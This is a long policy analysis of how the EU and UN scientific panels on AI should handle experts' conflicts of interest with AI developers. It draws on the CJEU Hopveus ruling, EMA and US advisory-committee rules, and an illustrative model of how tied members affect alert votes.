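ICCL argued that AI providers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel were not objectively impartial. It relied on the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 14 March 2024 in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA*.

D & A Pharma, a French company, applied in 2018 for permission to sell Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence. The European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines gave a negative opinion. The company asked for a re-examination. The committee convened a temporary group of experts for it and again gave a negative opinion. The European Commission refused the application in July 2020.

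The company objected to two members of the temporary group, whom the Court calls Expert A and Expert B. Expert A was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen. Expert B was at the time principal investigator in the European trial of AD 04, another company's drug for alcohol dependence. The General Court, the EU's lower court, saw no problem with either expert. It considered that the two alcohol drugs were not rivals, because AD 04 was for patients who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for patients who wanted to stop. It added that the group had adopted its conclusions collectively, that neither expert had led it, and that the company had no evidence that either had said anything biased.

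The Court of Justice rejected this reasoning. It held that EU institutions must offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt" about bias. Under this test, known as objective impartiality, a judge considers the expert's position and not her conduct. The company therefore did not have to show that Expert B had said anything unfair, which it could hardly have done because the group's discussions were confidential.

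The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a joint opinion does not remove the problem of one member's conflict of interest, because that member could still influence the discussion and outsiders would still have good reason to doubt the result. This applies to ordinary members as well as to those who lead the group. It would not be enough for an investigator working on a rival drug to join the discussion but leave before the final deliberations and the vote. The company sponsoring his trial could gain a great deal if the drug under review were refused. The Court also held that when the General Court assessed whether the drugs were rivals, it should have considered that a doctor might switch the same patient from one to the other.

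That rules out two popular ways of managing a conflict, diluting it in a larger group and abstaining from the vote. But the judgment does not require bodies to exclude everyone with a tie. The Court accepted that the need for the best scientific advice can justify relaxing the impartiality requirement somewhat, and it wanted restrictions to match the importance of each interest. However, the agency may not settle for inadequate restrictions "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available".

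ICCL also overstated the grounds on which the company won. The Court overturned the lower court's judgment because that court had erred on impartiality, but it annulled the Commission's refusal because the committee had convened a temporary expert group when a standing one existed for psychiatry. The agency's published guidelines promised applicants a standing group where their field had one. The judges never decided whether AD 04 and Hopveus were rivals. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), is less precise and reports that a member of the group had a conflict. Still, the judges wrote that such a conflict "substantially vitiates the procedure", and they cited their own 2019 ruling that a conflict on the agency's main committee could make the Commission's decision unlawful. Both points would strongly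 support a company with a clearer case than D & A Pharma's.

The agency's neurology advisers met on 11 March 2024 to discuss lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Because of the ruling, which came three days later, the agency annulled their advice and had to arrange a new meeting, as reported in Alzheimer Europe's *Lecanemab deliberations regarding the Marketing Authorisation Application in the EU* (2024).

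EMA then tightened its rules but continued to manage ties rather than ban them. According to its *Handling of competing interests* (2024), the revision would keep conflicted experts out of discussions as well as votes, and apply the same rules to temporary advisers as to committee members. An expert with a current interest in one drug would also have to avoid work on other drugs for the same condition.

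That last change matters most for AI. Drugs for alcohol dependence don't compete with drugs for Alzheimer's, so a medical expert who has to avoid one condition can work on many others. But nearly all general-purpose AI models compete with each other. By the same logic, an expert with a current interest in OpenAI should also stay out of discussions about Anthropic's and Google's models, leaving her little to do. Strict management of current ties may therefore amount to exclusion. That would go further than the EU panel's ban, which doesn't cover shares, even though a member with a large stake in one developer has a reason to want its rivals' models restricted.

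### Whether it applies to a panel that only advises

Like the EU's AI panel, the experts in the Hopveus case only gave advice. They reported to a committee that prepared the agency's opinion, and the Commission made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the experts' "potentially decisive influence" on the outcome rather than their formal powers, so an advisory role alone doesn't exempt the AI panel from the ruling.

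The panel's resemblance to that group depends on its task. A three-person team drafting an opinion on one company's model resembles it very closely. The full panel voting on a qualified alert resembles it less, although the Court did not base its reasoning on a count of votes. As ICCL noted in its submission, the draft let the AI Office decide whether to act on an alert. A court may see the panel's influence as modest if the Office tests the model itself and reaches its own conclusion, but the parallel with Hopveus is hard to avoid if the Office largely adopts the panel's reasoning.

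The ruling matters less when the panel gives general advice, such as how to test models for cyber risks. The ruling rests on a person's right to have their own affairs handled impartially under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and general advice doesn't settle any particular company's affairs. The Charter does not bind the UN, so for the UN panel the ruling is at most a useful analogy.

The threat of litigation also protects against only one kind of bias. A developer will sue over an expert with ties to its rival, as D & A Pharma did, but it has no reason to sue over an expert with ties to itself who persuaded the panel to go easy on it. The public would suffer from that leniency, but its members usually find it much harder to sue. ICCL is presumably more worried about lenient panels than harsh ones, so the judgment supports its position less than the letter suggests.

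### Past ties

The obvious objection to a strict bar is that somebody has to decide when a tie is over. ICCL's letter gives no cut-off, but *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) does. Written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative before the UN had settled the panel's design, the paper proposed that a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government draft the panel's annual report. A footnote defines direct ties as currently working for a government or the private sector, or earning significant consulting income from them, and expressly exempts former employees.

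Under that rule, Ines, the invented biosecurity specialist whose testing contract ended in December 2025, could have joined the committee the day after it ended. An engineer who left a developer on Friday could have joined on Saturday while still holding its shares. Yet read literally, the rule would exclude most professors in countries such as Germany, where they are civil servants and so count as government employees, which can't be what was intended.

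The *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024) restricts experts for three years after some ties end, but it lifts other restrictions as soon as an expert sells her shares or a company's grant to her institution runs out. Three years is also a long time in AI. Someone who left a developer in 2023 has not seen from the inside how companies test the models of 2026, so a long cut-off removes more useful knowledge than it would in medicine.

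Supporters of exclusion can admit that every cut-off is arbitrary, as a voting age is, and still defend a published date because candidates can plan around it and nobody at the AI Office has to weigh one professor's integrity against another's. But I doubt a date could settle the harder cases, which concern institutions.

Marta works for a non-profit that gets a third of its budget from one developer. The text of the Oxford proposal would exclude people with "significant indirect ties", which seems to describe her, but the footnote mentions only employees and consultants. The EU courts faced a similar problem in a 2023 case about a cancer drug from the company Pharma Mar. The General Court treated experts from a university hospital like employees of a drug company, and the Court of Justice ruled that this was wrong (IEU Monitoring, 2023). A rule that ignored such distinctions would exclude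 many people whose employers have only a remote stake in the outcome.

### Other biases

A strict ban also changes who is left to advise. McComas (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, observed that conflict rules often disqualify the scientists with the most experience of a product. Owners of blood banks, for example, generally don't sit on the US Food and Drug Administration's committee on blood products. On an AI panel, the equivalent would be people who have tested frontier models before release. Those who remained might rely more on published papers and be too trusting or too suspicious of what companies do in private.

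Some experts without ties would still have strong views. A lawyer who has campaigned for tougher enforcement for ten years may have no tie to any developer, and the same may be true of an economist who has spent as long arguing that regulation kills innovation. Supporters of exclusion can reply that a panel can balance opinions by including people who disagree, but that no obvious group of experts has financial interests that would offset ties to developers. This reply depends on somebody balancing the opinions, which a ban on ties does not ensure.

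Medical societies made a related complaint about the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) revised rules, which stop well short of a full ban. BioMed Alliance's *Medical societies call on EMA to maintain balanced approach to managing conflicts* (2024), written on behalf of 35 societies, warned that rigid rules would exclude leading experts, above all in rare diseases, where experts are few. EFA, a European federation of allergy and asthma patients' groups, feared the rules would also exclude patient representatives who had advised companies on what patients need. Both organisations speak for people the rules might exclude, so they have a stake in the outcome. The agency made no major changes in response to the consultation, according to EMA's *Revised rules on handling of competing interests published*.

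There is little hard evidence either way. In *Improving Scientific Advice to Government*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, an adviser with 30 years' experience on US science panels described undesirable side effects of tighter conflict rules, but acknowledged that this was only his impression and that nobody had collected data.

### Hearing tied experts without appointing them

The Commission could exclude experts with ties and still draw on their knowledge. In a note to its letter, ICCL suggested that if the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts, it should consider the conflicted ones for the AI Act's advisory forum. The forum brings together companies, campaign groups, academics and other stakeholders, so nobody expects its members to be neutral. Members can advise the Commission on general questions but can't issue qualified alerts.

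Morse and colleagues proposed something similar for the UN. Their expert committee would consult an industry council at least three times a year and take its comments on drafts of the annual report. The council could add footnotes to the report if its members were unanimous. Tied experts could also join the working groups that supply the committee with material, up to three in each. Companies could thus inform the report in several ways, while people without current ties would write it.

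Neither arrangement helps much when a panel needs to know something specific about one model. The European Medicines Agency's "expert witness" is a better precedent for that. If only a few people have the expertise the agency needs, it can invite someone with a disqualifying interest to testify, in writing or in person. Under the agency's policy, the witness is not a member of the group and takes no part in its discussions or conclusions. She attends only the part of the meeting at which the company is present, and the company may question her.

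An AI panel could treat Ines in this way, asking her how the developer ran its biosecurity tests and how much time outside testers got, then having her leave before it discussed whether the tests were adequate. Her evidence might still be slanted, but the members would know it came from her and could check it against other sources. If the panel took her evidence in writing and published it, people outside the panel could check it too.

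The arrangement has drawbacks. Her confidentiality agreement may stop her from answering the most useful questions, and she couldn't comment on a provider's confidential documents, which only the panel's drafters may see. ICCL wanted to give the panel better access to company information by removing the draft's references to trade secrets and relying on members' duty of professional secrecy. That would make exclusion more workable, since experts who can read a developer's internal test reports have less need for colleagues who used to work there.

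But a witness can answer only the questions she is asked. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so outside testers may have worked on an earlier version than the one released. Someone who has done this kind of testing would ask about that straight away, but a panel without such a member might never think to, and Ines, who has been told to answer questions and leave, might not bring it up.

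## The case for judging impartiality across the whole panel

In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) proposed testing the impartiality of the whole panel. An official who asks whether Ines has a conflict is testing only one expert, and so is ICCL when it proposes to turn her away. Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and took part in the technical negotiations over the AI Act. He wrote in a personal capacity, a month after applications for the EU panel closed. He argued that research grants, red-teaming contracts and policy work need not be a problem if the panel has "a decent number of experts without such ties" and "is impartial as a group".

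He sets two conditions, so he presumably thinks that numbers alone are not enough, but he defines neither. He still wants individual checks, since he accepts that the Commission must consider potential conflicts carefully. But he thinks an effective panel needs independent evaluators with direct experience of finding out what models can do, and many people gain that experience as Ines did, under contract to a developer.

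EU law has no panel-wide test for ties to developers. The European Commission (2025) asked each candidate in its call for experts to demonstrate independence individually. For the panel as a whole, the regulation requires a spread of expertise, aims for gender balance and sets nationality quotas, with at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. When the Commission replaces a member who leaves early, it must aim to preserve expertise, geography and gender balance, but it need not consider how many of the remaining members have ties to developers.

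### What "impartial as a group" could mean

The simplest way to judge impartiality across the whole panel is to require a minimum number of untied experts, meaning people with no current or recent tie to a developer. For the EU panel, 31 is a natural minimum because a qualified alert needs 31 votes, so that many untied members could issue one even if everyone else opposed it. The Oxford Martin proposal for the UN's working groups set a maximum for tied experts instead.

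A minimum for independent members is easy to publish and check. However, it treats a lecturer who once accepted a free conference ticket as no more independent than a former head of safety at a developer, and it gives the same weight to a member who drafts an opinion as to one who only skims it before the vote.

Zenner may instead have meant that members' interests should offset each other. If two experts have worked for OpenAI and two for Google, the panel as a whole might favour neither company, even though none of the four is neutral. A panel could be balanced in this way with very few or no members who are free of company ties, which is probably why he also asked for a decent number of them.

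On another reading, impartiality depends on who holds the key roles. The Chair has a say in who drafts an opinion, and only the three drafters may see a provider's confidential documents. Only the rapporteur can request those documents, so a rapporteur who is reluctant to trouble a former client can choose not to ask.

Zenner's own evidence supports this reading better than it supports a headcount. He credits much of the adoption of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to the Vice-Chairs of the drafting process, who had hands-on expertise and "put in countless hours". If a few energetic people decide what a large group produces, their ties matter far more than the average member's. Zenner also wants members in their 20s and 30s to do much of the work, and they are the most likely to be hoping for a job at a developer.

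Finally, a panel could be impartial because its procedure exposes bias before it does harm. Drafters would give their reasons in writing, dissenters could publish theirs, and outsiders would review the text. The EU rules contain parts of this procedure. Alerts must include reasons, and the panel's opinions are public except where they would reveal confidential information. If at least three members ask for a hearing with outside parties, the Chair may have the Secretariat organise one. The European Commission must then publish the hearing's participants and conclusions.

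But the regulation doesn't require the panel to publish dissents or send drafts to outside reviewers. The AI Office is supposed to check alerts, but it has only two weeks to process each one. That is not long to find an error the panel missed, particularly something the drafters left out.

### Ties to rival developers

Opposing ties offset each other best when the panel is judging one company's model. Suppose it must decide whether OpenAI's latest model poses a systemic risk. A member who hopes for more work from OpenAI has a reason to play the risk down, while one who owns shares in Google has a reason to play it up. If the two ties are about equally strong, the two members' votes roughly cancel out. Each also has a motive to expose the other's weak arguments, which might help the members without ties more than the cancelling of votes does.

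A member with ties to OpenAI and a member with ties to Google both gain from leniency when the panel considers a rule that binds every developer. For example, a requirement to give outside evaluators three months with each model before release would burden both companies. Adding people with ties to Anthropic or Meta would make the panel more biased towards leniency. A panel that is well balanced for discussing one model could therefore be badly unbalanced for discussing how to test all of them.

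Much of the EU panel's early work concerns the whole industry. At their November 2026 meeting, members spent the afternoon planning work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the European Commission. The panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss of control were a mixed case. A member with a tie to one company had reason to want tough questions for the other, but because the AI Office was writing to both, a tie to either one could also have made her prefer narrow questions.

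Some industry-wide rules do divide developers. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. A company just below that threshold would want it kept where it is, while a company far above it may welcome a lower one that covers a smaller rival. Panel members' interests could offset each other on such a question, but officials would have to work out who gains from each proposal to tell whether the panel was balanced.

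Even when the panel is judging a single model, a rival developer may prefer a mild finding. For example, if Google plans to release a model in the spring with the same capability that the panel is assessing in OpenAI's model, Google's shareholders would not want that capability judged dangerous. Outside evaluators are also a difficult case because they often work for several developers at once. Someone whose employer tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has no interest in seeing any of them punished.

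Offsetting one member's ties with another's also conflicts with confidentiality. If one member of a three-person drafting team had ties to OpenAI, the Commission could add someone tied to a rival, but that person would then see OpenAI's internal documents. Drafters must declare that they will use such information only for the task, but a company could reasonably object to having a competitor's former consultant read its security plans. The balance would have to come from the full panel, where members have less influence and less information.

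### Balance in American law

Since 1972, the Federal Advisory Committee Act has required most groups of outsiders that advise US federal agencies to have members who are "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the job the committee has to do. Because balance depends partly on the job, a committee that advises on how to measure a model's hacking skills can consist mostly of security specialists, but one that advises on who should pay for the tests probably needs companies, taxpayers and users.

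Judges have found fair balance hard to enforce. In 1989, a federal appeals court ruled on consumer groups' challenge to a committee on the microbiology of food, which had members from the food industry but no consumer advocate. The groups lost, and each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. One thought the law gave courts no usable standard, another thought the committee was balanced enough, and the third would have sided with the consumer groups. A European judge asked to enforce "a decent number" would have even less guidance.

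Balancing a committee's points of view never replaced the rules on individual conflicts. When an American agency appoints an outsider for her own expert judgement, she usually becomes a special government employee, and a criminal statute bars her from matters that would affect her finances. The agency can grant a waiver if its need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. It may also appoint representatives, who speak openly for an industry or another group and are exempt from these conflict rules. A developer's employee could sit on a committee in that role, and it would be clear that she wasn't there as a neutral expert. The EU's advisory forum has similar seats for companies, but the Scientific Panel doesn't.

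The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which write many of the scientific reports the US government commissions, distinguish more sharply between bias and conflict of interest. Under their 2003 policy, bias usually means an intellectual commitment, or a close association with a group that holds a particular view. The Academies accept that many well-informed people are biased in this sense, and they deal with it by appointing people who disagree with one another.

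The same policy defines a conflict of interest as an interest, ordinarily financial, that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. The Academies normally don't let anyone with a relevant conflict serve, however many colleagues lean the other way. They make an exception only if the conflict is unavoidable, and must then disclose it promptly and publicly. Congress wrote a similar rule into the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1997.

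### Bias, conflict and Zenner's argument

If the Academies are right, Zenner is using the remedy for bias to treat conflicts of interest. The difference between the two matters because people argue about their opinions openly. An expert who thinks chatbots give novices little help with biological weapons will defend that view with studies, a colleague who disagrees can challenge them, and either may change her mind. Debate can't do the same for an expert who wants another contract, because she doesn't mention it in the meeting and no study would change it.

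Two members with opposite conflicts are also no substitute for one impartial member. If one slants the facts in OpenAI's favour and the other in Google's, their colleagues get two slanted accounts, and both may leave out anything that both companies would prefer to keep quiet. There is also a legal problem in the EU, where the Court of Justice ruled in the Hopveus case that a joint opinion does not cure one member's conflict.

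Zenner could reply that many of the ties he has in mind would not be conflicts by the Academies' definition, which covers only current interests. An expired interest that can no longer affect someone's behaviour may still leave them with a bias, but a balanced panel can handle that. The EU has already banned members from having jobs or contracts with providers, at least where these could affect their judgement, which removes the most obvious conflicts before anyone considers the group's balance. Judging the panel as a whole would then be a second test, applied to people who had passed the first.

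That reply works for Ines on most questions. Her testing contract is over, and if she still thinks well of the developer, the panel can appoint someone who doesn't. It fails if the panel has to decide whether that developer's biosecurity tests were good enough, because she would be reviewing her own work, which the Academies also regard as a conflict. The reply also doesn't cover Pavel if the developer's grant currently pays his doctoral students, Marta, whose employer gets a third of its budget from one developer, or a member with a large shareholding.

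To keep those three, Zenner would have to rely on something like the Academies' exception for unavoidable conflicts. He would need to show that no expert without industry ties could do the same job, which depends on his claim that the best people often have such ties. The Academies judge this for one person and one committee at a time, so a general claim that expertise is scarce would not meet their standard. It seems reasonable to judge past ties and intellectual commitments across the group, but each member's current financial interests need a separate justification.

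The Academies also try to expose bias through procedure. They publish the names of provisional committee members and invite comments, so that outsiders can point out a missing viewpoint while there is still time to add it. Members discuss their backgrounds and possible biases with one another early in the committee's work, and independent reviewers read the draft report. The EU regulation provides for none of these steps. A public comment period would have added a few weeks to the Commission's selection, which took more than eight months.

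### An invented vote

The EU panel's voting rule partly determines how many experts without conflicts of interest it needs. Article 18(1) of the regulation requires 31 votes for a qualified alert, even if some of the 60 members are absent.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a model poses a systemic risk that warrants an alert, but the evidence is unclear. Each untied member votes for the alert with probability 0.6, and each tied member with probability 0.4. The votes are statistically independent.

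If all 60 members are untied, the expected number of votes for the alert is 60 × 0.6 = 36. The standard deviation, or how much the total typically differs from 36, is the square root of 60 × 0.6 × 0.4, about 3.8 votes. The total roughly follows a bell curve, so we can use 30.5 as the cutoff, halfway between failure at 30 votes and success at 31. That cutoff is 1.45 standard deviations below the expected total, so the alert passes about 93% of the time.

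Replacing an untied member with a tied one lowers the expected total by 0.2 votes. The standard deviation stays the same, because 0.4 × 0.6 equals 0.6 × 0.4. The last column of the table does not assume that members vote independently.

| Who votes | Votes needed | Expected votes for | Alert passes, independent votes | Alert passes, correlated votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 untied | 31 | 36 | 93% | 71% |
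| 50 untied, 10 tied | 31 | 34 | 82% | 64% |
| 40 untied, 20 tied | 31 | 32 | 65% | 56% |
| 30 untied, 30 tied | 31 | 30 | 45% | 48% |
| 40 untied, 20 recused | 31 | 24 | 2% | 17% |
| 40 untied, 20 recused | 21 | 24 | 87% | 70% |

If members vote independently, 10 tied members do modest damage and 30 do a great deal. A panel with exactly 31 untied members, the natural minimum, would issue this warranted alert only 47% of the time. The untied members could pass it alone if they all agreed, but they won't all agree when the case is unclear.

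Under the current rule, recusal reduces the alert's chance of passing much more than letting members with ties vote. Compared with an untied member, a member with ties who votes reduces the alert's expected votes by 0.2, while one who steps aside reduces them by 0.6, because her absence has the same effect as a vote against. If nine members have ties, the alert passes about 84% of the time when they all vote and about 51% of the time when they all step aside.

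Counting only the members who vote would solve this, as the last row shows, but the regulation would probably need an amendment. It would also let 21 people issue an alert in the name of a 60-member panel, which the company would almost certainly raise in court.

Ties matter less when the evidence is clear. If untied members vote for the alert with probability 0.7 and tied members with probability 0.5, the gap between them is as large as before, but a panel with 20 tied members still passes the alert about 98% of the time. Recusal remains a problem, because if those 20 step aside and the panel still needs 31 votes, the alert passes only 19% of the time.

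The panel could also issue an unwarranted alert. Suppose that untied members would vote for such an alert with probability 0.4 and tied members with probability 0.2. An entirely untied panel would issue it about 4% of the time, and a panel with 20 tied members well under 1% of the time. Lenient members therefore protect companies from false alarms. Whether this is worth missing many more real dangers depends on how bad each mistake is. A false alert is probably the less serious mistake, since an alert only leads the AI Office to look into the matter.

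The same model can represent rival developers. Suppose 10 of the 20 tied members have ties to the company under review and vote for a warranted alert with probability 0.4, while the other 10 have ties to a competitor and vote for it with probability 0.8. The expected number of votes for the alert is again 36, and it passes about 93% of the time, the same as if nobody had a tie. If the panel instead voted on a warranted rule for the whole industry, with the same majority required, all 20 tied members would vote for it with probability 0.4, and its chance of passing would drop to 65%.

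A request for a provider's documents is much less sensitive to ties because it needs the support of only 20 members, a third of the panel. A panel with 20 tied members would almost always authorise a warranted request, and would still do so about 93% of the time if all 20 stepped aside. A low threshold therefore gives some of the protection that people expect from balance, as long as the rapporteur makes the request.

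### Blocs and drafters

Real members don't vote independently. They read the same draft, listen to the same persuasive colleague and may have trained in the same laboratories. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.1 between any two votes, which is small enough that nobody watching two members would notice it. Across 60 members it adds up, and the standard deviation of the total grows from about 3.8 votes to about 10. (The normal approximation is also rougher here.)

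A panel with no tied members now issues the warranted alert only 71% of the time. With 20 tied members, the rate falls to 56%. That drop of 15 percentage points is about half the drop with independent votes. The number of tied members matters less when members tend to be right or wrong together. Replacing tied members with untied ones who all learned the subject from the same three professors would therefore help less than the first set of figures suggests.

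Correlation among only the tied members is more dangerous. Suppose all 20 vote as a bloc, for the alert with probability 0.4 and against it with probability 0.6, while the 40 untied members still decide independently. The alert almost always passes if the bloc supports it and almost always fails if the bloc doesn't, so it passes about 41% of the time, compared with 65% when the tied members decide separately. Such a bloc can form without anyone organising it, because twenty people who depend on the same kind of access to models may find the same arguments convincing.

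A rapporteur can do as much damage as a bloc. Suppose only the rapporteur on a panel of 60 has a tie. She plays down the danger without lying, by opening her draft with the developer's safeguards and putting the alarming test result in an annex. If the draft lowers each member's probability of voting for the alert from 0.6 to 0.5, the alert passes about 45% of the time, the same as on a panel where 30 members have ties. Even a drop to 0.55 reduces the alert's chance of passing to 74%.

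On these numbers, untied drafters do more for impartiality than a large untied majority among the voters. They are also easier to find, because each task needs only three. But the best person to draft an opinion on a model's biosecurity tests may be someone like Ines. The panel could have an untied rapporteur write the draft and Ines comment on it, without letting her see the provider's confidential documents and with her tie noted beside her comments.

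The probabilities are guesses, meant mainly to show which assumptions matter. For instance, if ties hardly change how experts vote, the gap between 0.6 and 0.4 shrinks and most of the problem goes away. Studies of real committees, mainly in medicine, give some idea of how large the gap is.

### The make-up of the EU panel

Applying Zenner's test to the 60 people on the EU panel requires a definition of a tie. A workable rule would count a member as tied if, in the five years before her appointment, she had a job with a developer of general-purpose models or did paid consulting or testing for one. It would also count anyone who declares shares in such a developer, or whose research group or employer received money or special model access from one during those years. Chatbot subscriptions and a university's enrolment software would not count.

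The total would count each member once, but the table behind it would list every tie by kind and by developer, since nobody can judge whether interests offset each other without knowing which developers they involve. Vague entries would go in a separate column. The count should use the declarations that the Commission publishes, despite their gaps.

Members' affiliations are a much weaker substitute. The European Commission says the members who don't work in academia come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. It lists no group from companies, as expected given the ban on working for a provider. One can therefore learn almost nothing from members' current employers about the ties Zenner had in mind.

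Announcements from institutions and the press identify employers for nine of the 60. The University of Cambridge employs three (Chair Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, José Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi), as does the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin). Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI* places Alessandro Abate at Oxford and Walter Quattrociocchi at Sapienza University in Rome. The ninth, Mantas Mazeika, works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, according to CAIS's *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026).

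Eight of the nine work at universities or a research institute and one at a non-profit, but that doesn't show how many have no ties to AI companies. Pavel would appear to have none if judged by his employer alone, because this count leaves out research grants, computing credits, past jobs, consulting, shares and relatives. It also excludes the other 51 members. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counts ten panel members among its affiliates, but some of them may be among the nine, and belonging to a research network is little evidence of who funds the research.

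Some of those 51 have well-known histories with developers. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton both used to work at OpenAI, Brundage until 2024. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. All three would count as tied under the rule above, but they also know things about frontier models that are hard to learn elsewhere, which is Zenner's point.

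Their histories also show how hard it is to tell which way a tie will bias an expert. In 2024 Hilton signed an open letter calling on AI companies to let current and former staff raise safety concerns in public. An official who assumed he would probably favor OpenAI because he used to work there might be wrong. Offsetting in general has this problem, because whoever balances the panel has to guess each member's leanings. Requiring a minimum number of members without ties avoids that guesswork.

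Affiliations are more useful for spotting votes that may be correlated. Five of the 60 panel members have belonged to the Cambridge research centre, including two former members, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto. People who have worked together may share assumptions about which risks matter, so these five votes may contain less independent information than five votes from five countries. The shared affiliation does not tie them to a developer or give a reason to doubt any of them.

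A count limited to developers would also miss ties to the body that receives the advice. The AI Office has appointed Abate as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The post may well help the panel and the Office work together, but one of the Office's own advisers would have a stake in judging, for example, whether it reacted too slowly to an alert. The EU's ban doesn't apply to the post because it covers only providers. The American Act is broader and requires safeguards against improper influence from both the appointing authority and special interests.

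If the declarations showed that too many members had ties to developers, the Commission would have limited room to correct this. By nationality, 49 of the 60 members count towards the four-fifths quota, one more than the minimum. No country that counts towards the quota may have more than three members, and Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a fully prepared expert. The regulation allows exceptions when a country has no suitable applicant or when the panel would otherwise lack expertise, but not when too many members have ties.

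## The case for protecting funding and evidence as well as membership

Even a panel whose members had no ties to any company would need somebody to pay for its meetings, draft its reports and supply its evidence. Suppose a donor offers to fund a brief on AI-assisted hacking, and nobody offers to fund one on the working conditions of people who label training data. Staff draw up a reading list mostly from developers' work, because developers publish the most about hacking. Honest experts then sign an accurate brief, but a donor chose its subject and it relies mainly on what companies were willing to release, and an official checking the members' declarations would find neither problem.

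Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden applied this argument to the UN panel in July 2026, a week after the panel released its preliminary report. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel had not shown how it secured its independence from industry or governments. They also want stricter rules on members' interests, but think such rules do too little without protection for the panel's funding, staff, agenda and evidence.

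### How governments set up the UN panel

According to Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had earlier represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, governments negotiating over the panel widely agreed that it needed protection from big technology companies. They disagreed about whether to protect it from governments too. Developing countries wanted governments to offer the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Many also wanted to keep the UN at arm's length, because its agencies compete with one another for mandates and donors.

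The resolution of August 2025 requires members to disclose their interests. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes these as financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. It presents disclosure and members' service in a personal capacity as the two safeguards of the panel's impartiality. But a member can disclose an interest to the UN without the public learning of it.

Oweke writes that governments left the panel's rules of procedure open because they couldn't agree on detailed principles. Two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write the rules and then apply them. The people with the most influence over the panel's reports would also decide how to handle conflicts of interest, including their own. On the EU panel, at least, officials who are not members make that decision.

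The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States had asked for the vote and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it saw a potential conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

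Digital Watch does not name that expert or give Ukraine's reasons. The panel's only Russian national is Andrei Neznamov, whom the United Nations lists as working for Sberbank. The Russian state owns a majority of Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat language models. If Ukraine meant him, it could have been worried about his ties to a government, to a developer or to both. A form designed to catch ties to companies would record his job but might not show that a state controls his employer.

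### Who paid for and drafted the preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. It did most of the work in more than 60 virtual meetings and a three-day plenary. On the report's last pages, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and help in kind. Omidyar Network is the philanthropic investment organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam.

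Three staff members of the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine people from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) acted as rapporteurs. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates this secretariat, although according to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to give it that role. According to a footnote, the drafting staff answer to the panel on content and to their university only on administrative matters, to protect the panel's independence. The footnote doesn't mention the nine rapporteurs.

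The United Nations also states that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the panel's findings need no UN approval. This protects the panel from censorship, but less so from influence through drafting. Whoever writes the first version of a paragraph decides what the members must argue to change, and tired members at their fiftieth online meeting probably leave much of it unchallenged.

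UN staff worked on the panel's text, so readers can't tell who wanted certain sentences about the UN in it. In one, the panel "proceeds from the premise" that the UN is the foremost global forum on risks of this scale. In another, it writes that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" countries pool the resources for developing AI. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* treats the fund as the panel's own proposed response, though the panel is supposed to be non-prescriptive. The members may well hold both views.

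Some of the agencies that supply staff also work closely with companies. According to Common Dreams, the press revealed on the day the panel released its report that the ITU was convening a separate commission on AI. The chief executive of Salesforce co-chairs it, and the chief executive of Amazon is a member. Two of the panel's nine rapporteurs came from the ITU. The connection is remote, and nothing suggests that anyone used it to influence the report, but panel members' declarations would not reveal it.

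### What the Umeå researchers objected to

Tucker and colleagues accept that the list of donors is not evidence of capture, but they object that it gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from in-kind help. Suppose the panel costs $5 million a year. The acknowledgement would read the same whether a foundation gave $50,000 or half the budget. The panel could lose the $50,000 without much trouble, but if the foundation gave half, staff hoping for a renewal might hesitate to write a harsh sentence about a company it liked.

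The panel also published no declarations of interests for individual members. The EU panel does, though its form has gaps. This criticism applies most strongly to members employed by developers. Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main job is at a big American technology company. Readers know that these members' employers have a stake in the report, but not whether the members own shares in their employer or stayed away when other members discussed its models.

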